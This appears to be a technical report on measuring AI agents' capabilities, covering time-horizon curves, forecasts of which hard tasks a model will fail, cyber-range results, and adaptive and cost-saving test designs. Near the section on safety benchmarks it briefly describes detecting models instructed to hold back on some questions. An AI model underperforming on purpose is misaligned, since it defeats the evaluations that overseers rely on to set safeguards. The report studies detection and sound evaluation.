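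The fall from 12 to 9 hours is the strangest result, because the altered data are strictly better than the model's real performance. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a failure there affects the fit heavily. At a predicted success rate of 99.9%, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours even as the 50% horizon fell.

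The effect is even larger for tasks longer than 30 hours, which the suite does not include. METR's two horizons for the original data imply a slope of about 0.6, which predicts that Opus 4.6 would solve 20% of tasks that take humans 120 hours. The steeper curve, produced by changing a few results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, predicts about 8%.

METR tried about ten other curves and methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. In METR's tests, the logistic curve with one slope for all AI models best predicted results on held-out task families. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than accuracy.

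The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 solved several of them on every attempt, while its predecessor had mostly failed them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be shorter than they look. To correct for this, METR adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise, so the correction is very uncertain.

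Most of METR's changes lower the horizon, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found one that raises it. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed ones makes the tasks look longer and raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. Its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses the longer tasks of a new suite, TH2, and adds a second statistical model, MCI, alongside the time horizon. METR says there that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

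### Learning difficulty from results

The time a task takes humans is only a proxy for how hard it is for an AI system. Suppose the model has no chance on nine of the ten tasks in band D and a one-in-five chance on the tenth. Its average success rate is still 2%, but running the tenth task alone would provide about four-fifths of the information the evaluator expected from the whole band, at a tenth of the cost. To find that task, the evaluator needs to know each task's difficulty.

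Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated these difficulties from METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their statistical model, like METR's, starts from human time, but it lets the data determine the shape of the relationship. It then adds one adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself:

$$b_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\text{family effect}+\text{task effect}$$

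Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, mostly because they did better for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

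The estimated abilities, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. METR's plot may therefore measure general ability well even where its units of time are misleading.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) leaves human time out of the fit altogether. It fitted the two-parameter model to success and failure on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties with human times on the METR tasks. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long. This relationship can be used to estimate human times for benchmarks where nobody has timed a human. *BRIDGE* estimated the doubling time of the horizon at about six months.

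Their table of results was only 51% complete, which they judged sufficient for stable estimates. But one of their choices would be risky in a search for rare successes. For METR's tasks, which AI models attempted several times, they recorded a success only if the model solved the task on at least half of its attempts. A model that solved each task in band D on one attempt in ten would be recorded as failing them all.

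Liu and colleagues also dropped every task in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, that no AI model had solved, because its estimated difficulty would be unreliable. The reason is visible in the likelihood. If $\theta_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$, the probability that every model fails a task is

$$\prod_j\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta_j-b)}}\right)$$

and this keeps growing as $b$ increases. The best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A finite estimate is possible only if the analyst assumes something further, such as a prior distribution or a link to human time. Failures can show that a task is at least so hard, but only a success can show that it is no harder.

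A milder form of the problem appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the AI model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. To fix the scale, they gave an easy benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

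The index covers a much wider range of ability than any single benchmark, and it agrees fairly well with METR's measurements. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 translates into a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. On the newest and hardest benchmarks, however, nearly all scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. An evaluator who used these difficulty estimates to decide what to skip would be too confident that the next model will fail.

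### Where agents depart from the curve

Schools calibrate exam questions on large numbers of students, while agent evaluators have a few dozen AI models, many of them closely related, and a few hundred tasks. At a slope of 0.6, a task with an even chance of success provides only 0.09 units of information about the logarithm of the horizon. To estimate the horizon to within a factor of two in either direction, METR would need about 90 unrelated tasks with lengths near the horizon, even if it already knew the slope.

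Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's curve were right and all attempts were independent, an AI model would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. They therefore include the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends in their fit. They also include a family effect to account for correlation between related tasks. This estimates the correlation from the data, whereas METR's square-root weighting assumes it.

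These formulas also describe the combined ability of an AI model and its scaffold. Much of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, comes from outside groups that used different scaffolds. A better scaffold would distort the analysis only slightly if it raised ability by a fixed amount. If it helps mainly on long tasks, such as by preserving notes when the model runs out of memory, it also changes the slope, and results from the old scaffold will underestimate the model's success on band D.

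A single number cannot describe an AI model with uneven skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. Even within METR's software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. The average correlation between the tasks that different AI models could solve was about 0.73, so a common scale is useful, but its predictions can still be wrong. A model that is unusually good at breaking into networks could succeed at attacks that its general ability would predict it to fail.

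Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not even predict its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

Predictions for band D depend most on the far end of the curve, which has the least data. Band D begins at 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its older suite unreliable. METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic. If the example tasks keep their positions on the difficulty scale, a Cauchy curve that exactly matches the predicted success rates on bands B and C gives 91% on band A, where the logistic gives 97%. Ten attempts would hardly be enough to distinguish the two. On band D, the Cauchy curve gives 7% instead of 2%, most of the way to the 10% that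 would require safeguards. METR's test on held-out families did not favour the Cauchy curve, but that test could use only the tasks METR had.

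## How often predicted failures turn out to be successes

An evaluator might expect a model to fail band D because an earlier model failed the same tasks, because the tasks take humans much longer than the model's time horizon, or because the model has already failed easier tasks of the same kind or scored poorly on cheaper benchmarks. A statistical predictor trained on other agents' results may also predict a low chance of success. Nobody seems to have published a general figure for how often such forecasts are wrong. The evidence consists of a few comparisons between successive models, some forecasts later checked against measurements, and two papers from 2026 on predicting agents' results.

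### When an earlier model failed

The simplest rule is to skip whatever the last model failed. In its March 2026 analysis, METR listed the public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not solved on every attempt, with the results of its successor, Opus 4.6:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| NanoGPT chat RL | 0% | 100% |
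| Rust CodeContests inference | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | 50% | 100% |

An evaluator who skipped the three tasks with a score of 0% would have been right about one and badly wrong about two. Three tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, since this result is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. METR also made the list to find out why Opus 4.6 did so well on public tasks, so results on METR's other tasks probably changed less.

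AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run that finished (11 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

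GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs on this network, which puts a 95% lower bound of 76% on its success rate. Failures by GPT-5.6 Sol could not have ruled this out, however many there were, because an upper bound applies only to the model that made the attempts. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for a capability test. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, so the network was somewhat easier to attack than the one AISI had in mind when it expected the range to last.

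Other predicted failures held. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Elite challenges. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on everything below that level but still solved none of them. Anyone who skipped the Elite challenges because Sol had failed them would have missed no successes.

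### Easier tasks and longer tasks

The FrontierCyber results give less support to the practice of starting with easy tasks and stopping when the model does badly. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. An evaluator who saw only the easy results might have decided that the hard challenges weren't worth running.

The time a task takes humans can mislead in the same way. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* points out that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of METR's tasks that take humans 2 to 4 hours, but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Human time predicts difficulty well across a range from seconds to days, but within the narrow range where an evaluator decides what to skip, the particular tasks in the suite can matter more than their length.

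Evaluators can also misread the time horizon as a limit beyond which a model is sure to fail. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an April report from Epoch AI that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, a MirrorCode program that Epoch AI expects would take a human engineer weeks. The model's horizon is only 12 hours, but METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow enough that it still predicts a 24% chance of success on a task that takes two 40-hour weeks.

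Forecasts based on task length also go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the recent doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Raising a success rate from 2% to 10% requires a horizon 5.4 times as long if the slope is 1, or 17 times as long if it is 0.6. At that pace, if the best current model has a 2% chance of completing a task, the best model available 10 to 17 months later would have a 10% chance.

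Progress can be faster than the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In mid-January, Cotra made predictions about software engineering for 2026, and weeks later she wrote that they already felt "much too conservative".

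### Forecasts from cheaper benchmarks

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to predict agents' scores from questions that don't require an agent. They used 14 AI models and 19 ordinary benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. For each of four agent benchmarks, they chose 100 questions from the ordinary ones. Some were the questions on which models' results best matched their ranking on the agent benchmark, and others also captured broad differences among the models. They then used linear regression to predict a model's score from its answers. They tested the method by leaving out one model at a time, choosing the questions and fitting the regression on the other 13, and predicting the left-out model's score.

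| Agent benchmark | Average error, percentage points | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 84% |

The predictions cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. Song and colleagues suggest using them to screen models, so that developers pay for a full evaluation only if a model is likely to be competitive.

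This is a sensible way to decide which of several versions of a model to develop further, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to test for a dangerous capability. In the example suite, a dangerous model's expected total is only two percentage points above a harmless one's, which is about half of PACE's average error. PACE also predicts only a benchmark's total, not the results of individual tasks, so its results can't show how often a model solves the tasks it was least likely to solve.

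The choice of questions is also a reason for caution. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only bug fixes, yet 65 of the 100 questions used to predict scores on it test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models most sharply, whereas most models can already do the direct coding questions. The prediction therefore depends on visual and coding ability rising together. Training a model heavily on long coding projects could improve its coding without changing its score on visual puzzles, which would make the prediction less reliable.

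Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used to fit the regression. Their test probably understates this problem, because 11 of the 14 models had a related model from the same developer in the set. When they left out Opus 4.6, for example, the regression could still use data from Opus 4.5.

Forecasts of METR's time horizons have done fairly well by comparison, though the record is short. According to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes, almost twice the forecast. The forecast still fell inside METR's 95% interval, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

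An error of that size would matter little on band D. With a slope between 0.6 and 1, nearly doubling the horizon raises a 2% chance of success to between 3% and 4%. If evaluators misjudged only general ability, and by no more than this, they could trust most of their predicted failures.

The measurements are too imprecise to test such forecasts strictly. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports that METR's first interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 hours to nearly 98. Two forecasts that differed by a factor of 16 could therefore both have counted as correct. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the central estimate from 14.5 hours to 12.

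Some forecasts are never checked against a measurement. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* estimates time horizons from a capability index that Anthropic publishes for its own models. The estimate for Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 hours to 15.4 hours when Anthropic based the index on 11 evaluations instead of 25. Without a METR measurement of Opus 4.7, no one could tell which estimate was more accurate.

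### Predictors for individual tasks

An evaluator deciding which tasks to skip needs a forecast for each one. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for four coding benchmarks. It extends the one-parameter item response model with two features that let it forecast new cases.

Ge and colleagues use a regression, trained on tasks with known difficulties, to estimate the difficulty of a task no agent has tried. Claude Opus 4.6 rates the task on questions such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how complex the reference solution is. GPT-5.4 explores the task's files and rates the size of the codebase and how widely the solution is spread across it. The regression uses these ratings, along with an open AI model's internal representation of the task and its solution.

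They treat an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the AI model and a part for the scaffold. This lets them forecast results for a new pairing, as long as the data already include the model with another scaffold and the scaffold with another model.

Ge and colleagues measure accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

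| What is new to the predictor | AUC | AUC of a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Pairings of a known model with a known scaffold | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.67–0.74 | 0.57–0.64 |
| An AI model or scaffold with no earlier results | no forecast possible | |

For new tasks, the baseline is the agent's overall success rate, and for new pairings it is the share of other agents that solved the task. Much of the apparent accuracy on new pairings therefore comes from knowing which tasks other agents fail.

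Forecasts are weakest for new benchmarks, and Ge and colleagues call these forecasts "a coarse first estimate". Reference solutions improve forecasts. On GSO, the hardest of the four benchmarks, adding them raised the AUC of a predictor based on the ratings from 0.73 to 0.77. Evaluators may have no reference solutions for very long or open-ended tasks, the kind they most want to skip.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Developers want to know whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, and the method can't forecast a new model's results until the model has attempted some tasks.

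### Accuracy below 5%

AUC measures only the order of the forecasts, so a high AUC doesn't show that a predictor is safe to use for skipping tasks. Changing every 2% forecast in the example suite to 10% wouldn't change the order, so the AUC would stay the same. The expected AUC is about 0.93 if all the forecasts in the suite are right. It falls only to 0.90 if the true success rate on band D is 10% instead of the predicted 2%, and a reader would still think the predictor was excellent.

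What the evaluator needs is calibration, which means that events with a forecast of 2% happen about 2% of the time. To check it for likely skips, take every attempt $i$ with a forecast $p_i$ under 5%, record $y_i=1$ for a success and $0$ for a failure, and divide the actual number of successes by the expected number:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{p_i<0.05} y_i}{\sum_{p_i<0.05} p_i}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the low forecasts are right on average. If they average 2%, a ratio of 5 means that the model succeeds 10% of the time.

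Neither paper reports how often predicted failures turned out to be successes. Ge and colleagues give only AUCs, and Song and colleagues have no task-level forecasts. The rate should be fairly easy to calculate for Ge and colleagues' predictor, because they used public task-by-task results and released their code. Of 100 independent attempts, each forecast to have a 2% chance of success, about two should succeed if the forecasts are right and about ten if the true rate is 10%. Distinguishing 2% from 3% would take well over a thousand attempts.

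There is reason to expect the ratio to exceed 1, even when the predictor's estimates of ability are unbiased. A 2% forecast can be too high by at most two percentage points, but it can be too low by far more. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues' estimate of an agent's ability before it had attempted any task was off by 0.79 units on average, even for known models with known scaffolds. If errors of that size follow a bell curve centered on zero, the average success rate on band D across many such agents would be about 3.1%, roughly one and a half times the forecast.

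### Why the errors come together

Ge and colleagues' formula for the chance of success also shows why many forecasts can fail at once:

$$p=\sigma(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-b_{\text{task}})$$

An error in a task's difficulty $b_{\text{task}}$ affects only that task's forecast, and such errors tend to cancel out across a suite. The two ability terms appear in every forecast, so if a new model or scaffold raises either of them, all the old forecasts become too low.

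Their estimates give an idea of the size of these changes:

| Change | Gain in ability | Success rate on a task that was at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 0.73 | 4% |
| Claude Code scaffold to ForgeCode | 1.48 | 8% |
| Both | 2.21 | 16% |

With both changes, the expected number of successes on one pass through band D rises from 0.2 to 1.6. The scaffold estimates are rough because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. A different scaffold doesn't always help. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* reports that METR tried Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and found no significant difference.

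Some tasks also improved much more from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than the average gain suggests. The model went from almost never solving NanoGPT chat RL to solving it every time, and a shift of 0.73 units is too small to explain that. Such jumps can also cluster, because tasks often share an obstacle, and a model that acquires the missing skill can start solving every task that lacked only that. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems in general, and all four machine-learning tasks in its table are of that type.

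A larger token budget has a similar effect on long tasks. AISI found that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite on every attempt. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. An evaluator who raises the budget therefore has to reconsider every forecast based on attempts that ran out of tokens.

After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model with further training. The newer checkpoint solved a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A list of tasks to skip for "Mythos Preview" would have been out of date, and this would have been easy to miss because the model's name hadn't changed.

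Several unexpected successes are much more likely if the predictions might share an error. If each task in band D has exactly a 2% chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts is about 1 in 1,200. If the evaluator's estimate of the model's ability is as uncertain as Ge and colleagues' was, that chance rises to about 1 in 75, and there is a 4% chance that the model's true success rate on the band is at least 10%.

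Because of the same dependence, one success on a band D task raises the expected success rate on the other nine from 3.1% to about 7% under these assumptions. An evaluator who skips all ten gets no such warning, which is one reason to run a few of them at random.

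## Choosing which task to run next

An evaluator with a forecast for every task can run the tasks one at a time and use each result to choose the next. Examiners call this computerised adaptive testing and use it to estimate a student's ability with far fewer questions. It can also make agent evaluations much cheaper, mainly by leaving tasks like those in band D until last.

### The adaptive loop

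The method needs a set of tasks whose difficulties the evaluator has already estimated. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a prior, a probability distribution for the model's ability before it has attempted anything.
2. Run the task with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. If all slopes are equal, this is the task whose predicted success rate is closest to 50%.
3. Update the ability estimate and its standard error.
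4. Stop if the standard error has reached the target. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For the example suite, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on the predicted ability of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. That is about as uncertain as Ge and colleagues' forecasts for agents that had not yet attempted any tasks. With a slope of 1, the most probable ability after each result solves the first equation below, and the second gives its standard error:

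$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)-\hat\theta=0,\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

The term $-\hat\theta$ comes from the prior and pulls the estimate back towards 0. The first four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Band chosen | Result | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | B | success | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 2 | B | success | 0.45 | 0.86 |
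| 3 | B | success | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 4 | C | failure | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Three successes raise the estimate far enough to make band C more informative than band B, so the fourth task comes from band C. The failure lowers the estimate again, making the two bands almost equally informative.

If the model performs as predicted overall, the standard error falls to 0.5 after all ten tasks in band B and seven in band C, which cost $1,250 in total. A full pass costs $11,720 and only reduces the standard error to 0.45.

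Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system of this kind, called ATLAS, for question-and-answer benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty of the questions from the answers of more than 3,000 AI models, holding out a tenth of the models for testing. ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0. After the first question, it picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type. It asks between 30 and 500 questions, stopping before 500 if the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen level.

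With a target of 0.1, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into ordinary scores, the average errors were much closer, at 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random questions, so the main advantage of ATLAS is that it needs fewer questions.

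The stopping rule was also too optimistic on HellaSwag. A standard error of 0.1 should correspond to an average error of about 0.08, but the measured average was about twice that. The standard error is calculated from a statistical model, so it is unreliable if that model is.

### Information per dollar

ATLAS treats all questions as equally expensive, which would be a poor assumption for the example suite, where a task in band D costs 500 times as much as one in band A. The simplest correction is to divide each task's information by its cost:

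| Band | Information per attempt | Cost of one attempt | Information per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.029 | $2 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.21 | $20 | 0.011 |
| C | 0.13 | $150 | 0.0009 |
| D | 0.020 | $1,000 | 0.00002 |

An evaluator who maximises information per dollar runs band A first because it is cheap, then band B and half of band C. This brings the standard error to 0.5 for $970, compared with $1,250 when the evaluator ignores cost. Getting as much information from band D as from one $200 pass through band B would take $110,000 worth of attempts.

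Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this kind of rule on 65 AI models and 109,564 questions. They estimated the tokens each question would take from the average that earlier models had needed. After 16 adaptively chosen questions, their method could predict a new model's scores on 112 other sets of questions with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Dividing each question's information by its token estimate cut the tokens needed for that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the questions with the lowest token estimates did not work.

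The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose token use depends heavily on their settings. Costs are probably even harder to predict for agents, which may keep going until they reach a limit.

In the example suite, an evaluator following either rule would run band D only after everything else. If the evaluator allows repeated attempts and ignores cost, a band D task becomes the best choice once the ability estimate implies a 25% success rate on it. If the evaluator divides by cost, another attempt at band C remains the better choice until the estimated success rate on band D reaches 84%. The threshold for further safeguards is 10%, so under both rules the evaluator would run band D only when the model already appeared to be far above that threshold.

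This is because the rules are designed to estimate a single number, the model's ability, as efficiently as possible. The curve then converts that number into a success rate on band D. Running tasks from band D adds little information if the curve is right. But if the curve is wrong for the hardest tasks, the standard error will still be small, because its formula assumes the curve is right.

### Adaptive tests of safety

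Two groups have tried adaptive testing on safety benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how well a shortened test ranked ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, the ranking from six adaptively chosen prompts had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark, compared with about 0.73 for six random prompts. The method cut the cost of testing by at least 80% on every benchmark where it reached a correlation of 0.90.

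However, adaptive selection didn't always beat random choice. Random prompts did as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions reached 0.90, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection helps most when a few questions separate models much more sharply than the rest, though this explains only part of the pattern.

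*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined how accurately short tests recovered scores, using eight benchmarks and 192 models. With ten questions, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% less error than random selection on three of the benchmarks, including HarmBench. The advantage shrank as the tests grew longer, and by 50 questions random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight.

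These results support short adaptive tests for routine monitoring, such as checking whether a small update has changed a model's behaviour. They provide much less evidence about rare capabilities. All the questions are single prompts, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed those on which every model had behaved the same way, because such questions can't distinguish between the models. A task no model has solved would be removed for the same reason. The researchers also warn that a shortened test may not stay informative for future models.

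Their paper includes a method for detecting when a model doesn't follow the curve. It calculates how probable the model's whole pattern of results is at its estimated ability, so a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones stands out. In their tests, this caught about nine in ten models that they had instructed to hold back on only some questions. An adaptive test yields little evidence for this check because it concentrates on tasks where either result would be unsurprising. In the example suite, a success on band D would be the clearest sign that the curve was wrong, but the adaptive rules would rarely select a task from that band.

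### Keeping the tasks in the middle

Most agent benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of tasks, and evaluators may want every agent to attempt the same ones. Ndzomga applies the reasoning behind adaptive testing but fixes the selection in advance, keeping only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. The information a task provides falls to half its maximum at success rates of about 15% and 85%. Ndzomga chose the narrower range to remove about half the tasks.

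Ndzomga tested the filter on results from eight agent benchmarks. The largest set, from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covered 101 agents, 23 scaffolds and 89 command-line tasks. In each test, Ndzomga selected tasks using one group of agents, then checked how well results on those tasks ranked agents outside the group. Some tests held out single agents, some held out every agent with a particular scaffold, and others used older agents to predict how newer ones would rank. Every selection method selected the same number of tasks.

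| Tasks selected | Average correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| Solved by 30–70% of past attempts | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Evenly spread across difficulties | 0.88 |
| Added one at a time to best predict past scores | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

Excluding SciCode, a benchmark on which only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range, the filter's average is 0.94. Its worst result on the other benchmarks was 0.87, while a random selection could give a result as low as 0.54. An evaluator makes only one selection, so random selection is riskier than its average suggests.

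Choosing the easiest tasks did well partly because it often selected the same tasks as the middle-range filter. On a benchmark where most tasks are hard, the easiest half includes most of the middle range. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, only 14% of the tasks overlapped, and the filter clearly did better.

The filter's median saving per agent ranged from about $10 on TAU-bench Airline, which simulates customer service, to $189 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. Someone has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark before the filter is usable, and about 15 before it is stable.

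Even when Ndzomga held out whole scaffolds, the best selection method for each benchmark still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. On Online Mind2Web, the correlation between rankings stayed above 0.90 even as score predictions became worse than guessing the average score for every agent. A new scaffold can shift or stretch the scores of all its agents, making score predictions inaccurate without changing the agents' order.

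Ndzomga concludes that the filter works mainly because it excludes the hardest tasks, which add "noise rather than signal". This is true of rankings, but the test was almost certain to show it, because it compares each short ranking with a ranking by total score, to which the hardest tasks contribute almost nothing. If two agents differed only in that one occasionally solved a task in band D, a method that missed the difference would do only slightly worse on this test.

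### Other ways to shorten agent tests

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, used a version of the filter to estimate the full score from the success rate on middling tasks, a use that Ndzomga advises against. They ran the 20% of tasks with past success rates closest to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, the estimate was off by a median of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a random 20%. The filter beat random selection on only two of ten benchmarks.

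Their best method for estimating scores groups tasks by features such as type, software project, length and, where the benchmark provides one, a difficulty label, then takes one task from each group in turn. It doesn't use past results. For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, this reduced the cost of running SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47 and gave a score within 0.8 percentage points of the full result.

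*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing tasks only for how informative they are can select tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes score estimates worse. Its method therefore groups tasks by past success rate, gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to its size, and chooses the most informative tasks within each group. With a tenth of the tasks, the average error in its score estimates across four software benchmarks was about 4 percentage points. In the example suite, the same approach would run one task from each band, including band D, for $1,172.

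*cua-speedrun* (2026) also found an advantage in covering the whole range of difficulty. When 32 tasks were chosen from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, random choice within difficulty groups had an average error of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for a method based on item response theory. The method based on item response theory learned from only eight agents' results, which may be why it did so much worse than similar methods trained on hundreds of models.

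Another way to save money is to learn more from each attempt. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) do this using the trace, a record of what the agent did during the attempt. For each task, a language model lists things to look for, such as how the agent found the relevant code and whether it reran the tests. The model then summarises the stored traces of earlier agents under those headings. Johnson and Helm summarise the new agent's traces in the same way, find the earlier agents that worked most similarly, and use their scores to predict the new agent's score. They average this prediction with one from item response theory.

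After one random task on SWE-bench Verified, the combined prediction was off by an average of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for item response theory alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the error fell less, from 13.7 to 12.2. Assuming a price of $2 per task, getting the error on SWE-bench Verified below 10 points cost $2 with the combined prediction, $10 with item response theory alone, and $40 with the plain success rate.

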